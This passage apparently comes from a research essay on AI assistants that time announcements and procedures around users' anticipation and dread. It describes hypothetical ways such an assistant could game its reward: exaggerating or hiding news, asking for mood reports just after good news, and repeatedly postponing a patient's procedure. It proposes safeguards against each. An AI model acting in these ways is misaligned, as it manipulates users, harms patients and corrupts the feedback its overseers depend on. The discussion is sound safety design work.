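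Liang and colleagues keep their simulated outcomes separate from what the assistant said, so it can't improve its score by saying something different. The same idea would work for anticipation. The learner could estimate how a user would feel after a standard, accurate announcement, and choose dates using that estimate regardless of what it actually tells the user. It would then gain nothing from exaggerating a holiday or hiding an operation, but also nothing from explaining the anesthetic to a frightened patient, so reassurance would have to be a separate duty.

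Carroll and colleagues find that limiting how far ahead the assistant plans, which seems an easy safeguard against slow manipulation, removes some incentives for influence but creates others. The limit can also prolong dread. An assistant that looks only seven days ahead counts 14 units of dread in waiting for a procedure 20 days away and 120 units of pain in having it today, so it will choose to wait. If it can also postpone the procedure, it will do so each time the date comes within seven days, and the patient will dread it indefinitely.

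The diary also has to be protected from the assistant's influence. If the assistant decides when to ask how the user feels, it can learn to ask just after good news. A separate program should therefore send the prompts at random times, even though this means more interruptions.

When the assistant can't tell which explanation is true, it can still act if they all lead to the same choice. With the smallest weight on later pain that fits the patient's choice, waiting is better under all three models of the procedure if the alternative to going today is less than 10 days away. If the alternative is more than 40 days away, going today is better under all three. The assistant needs to consult the patient only about waits in between. It should ask in general terms and before any procedure is due, because the patient would learn from a question about a particular operation that one is coming.
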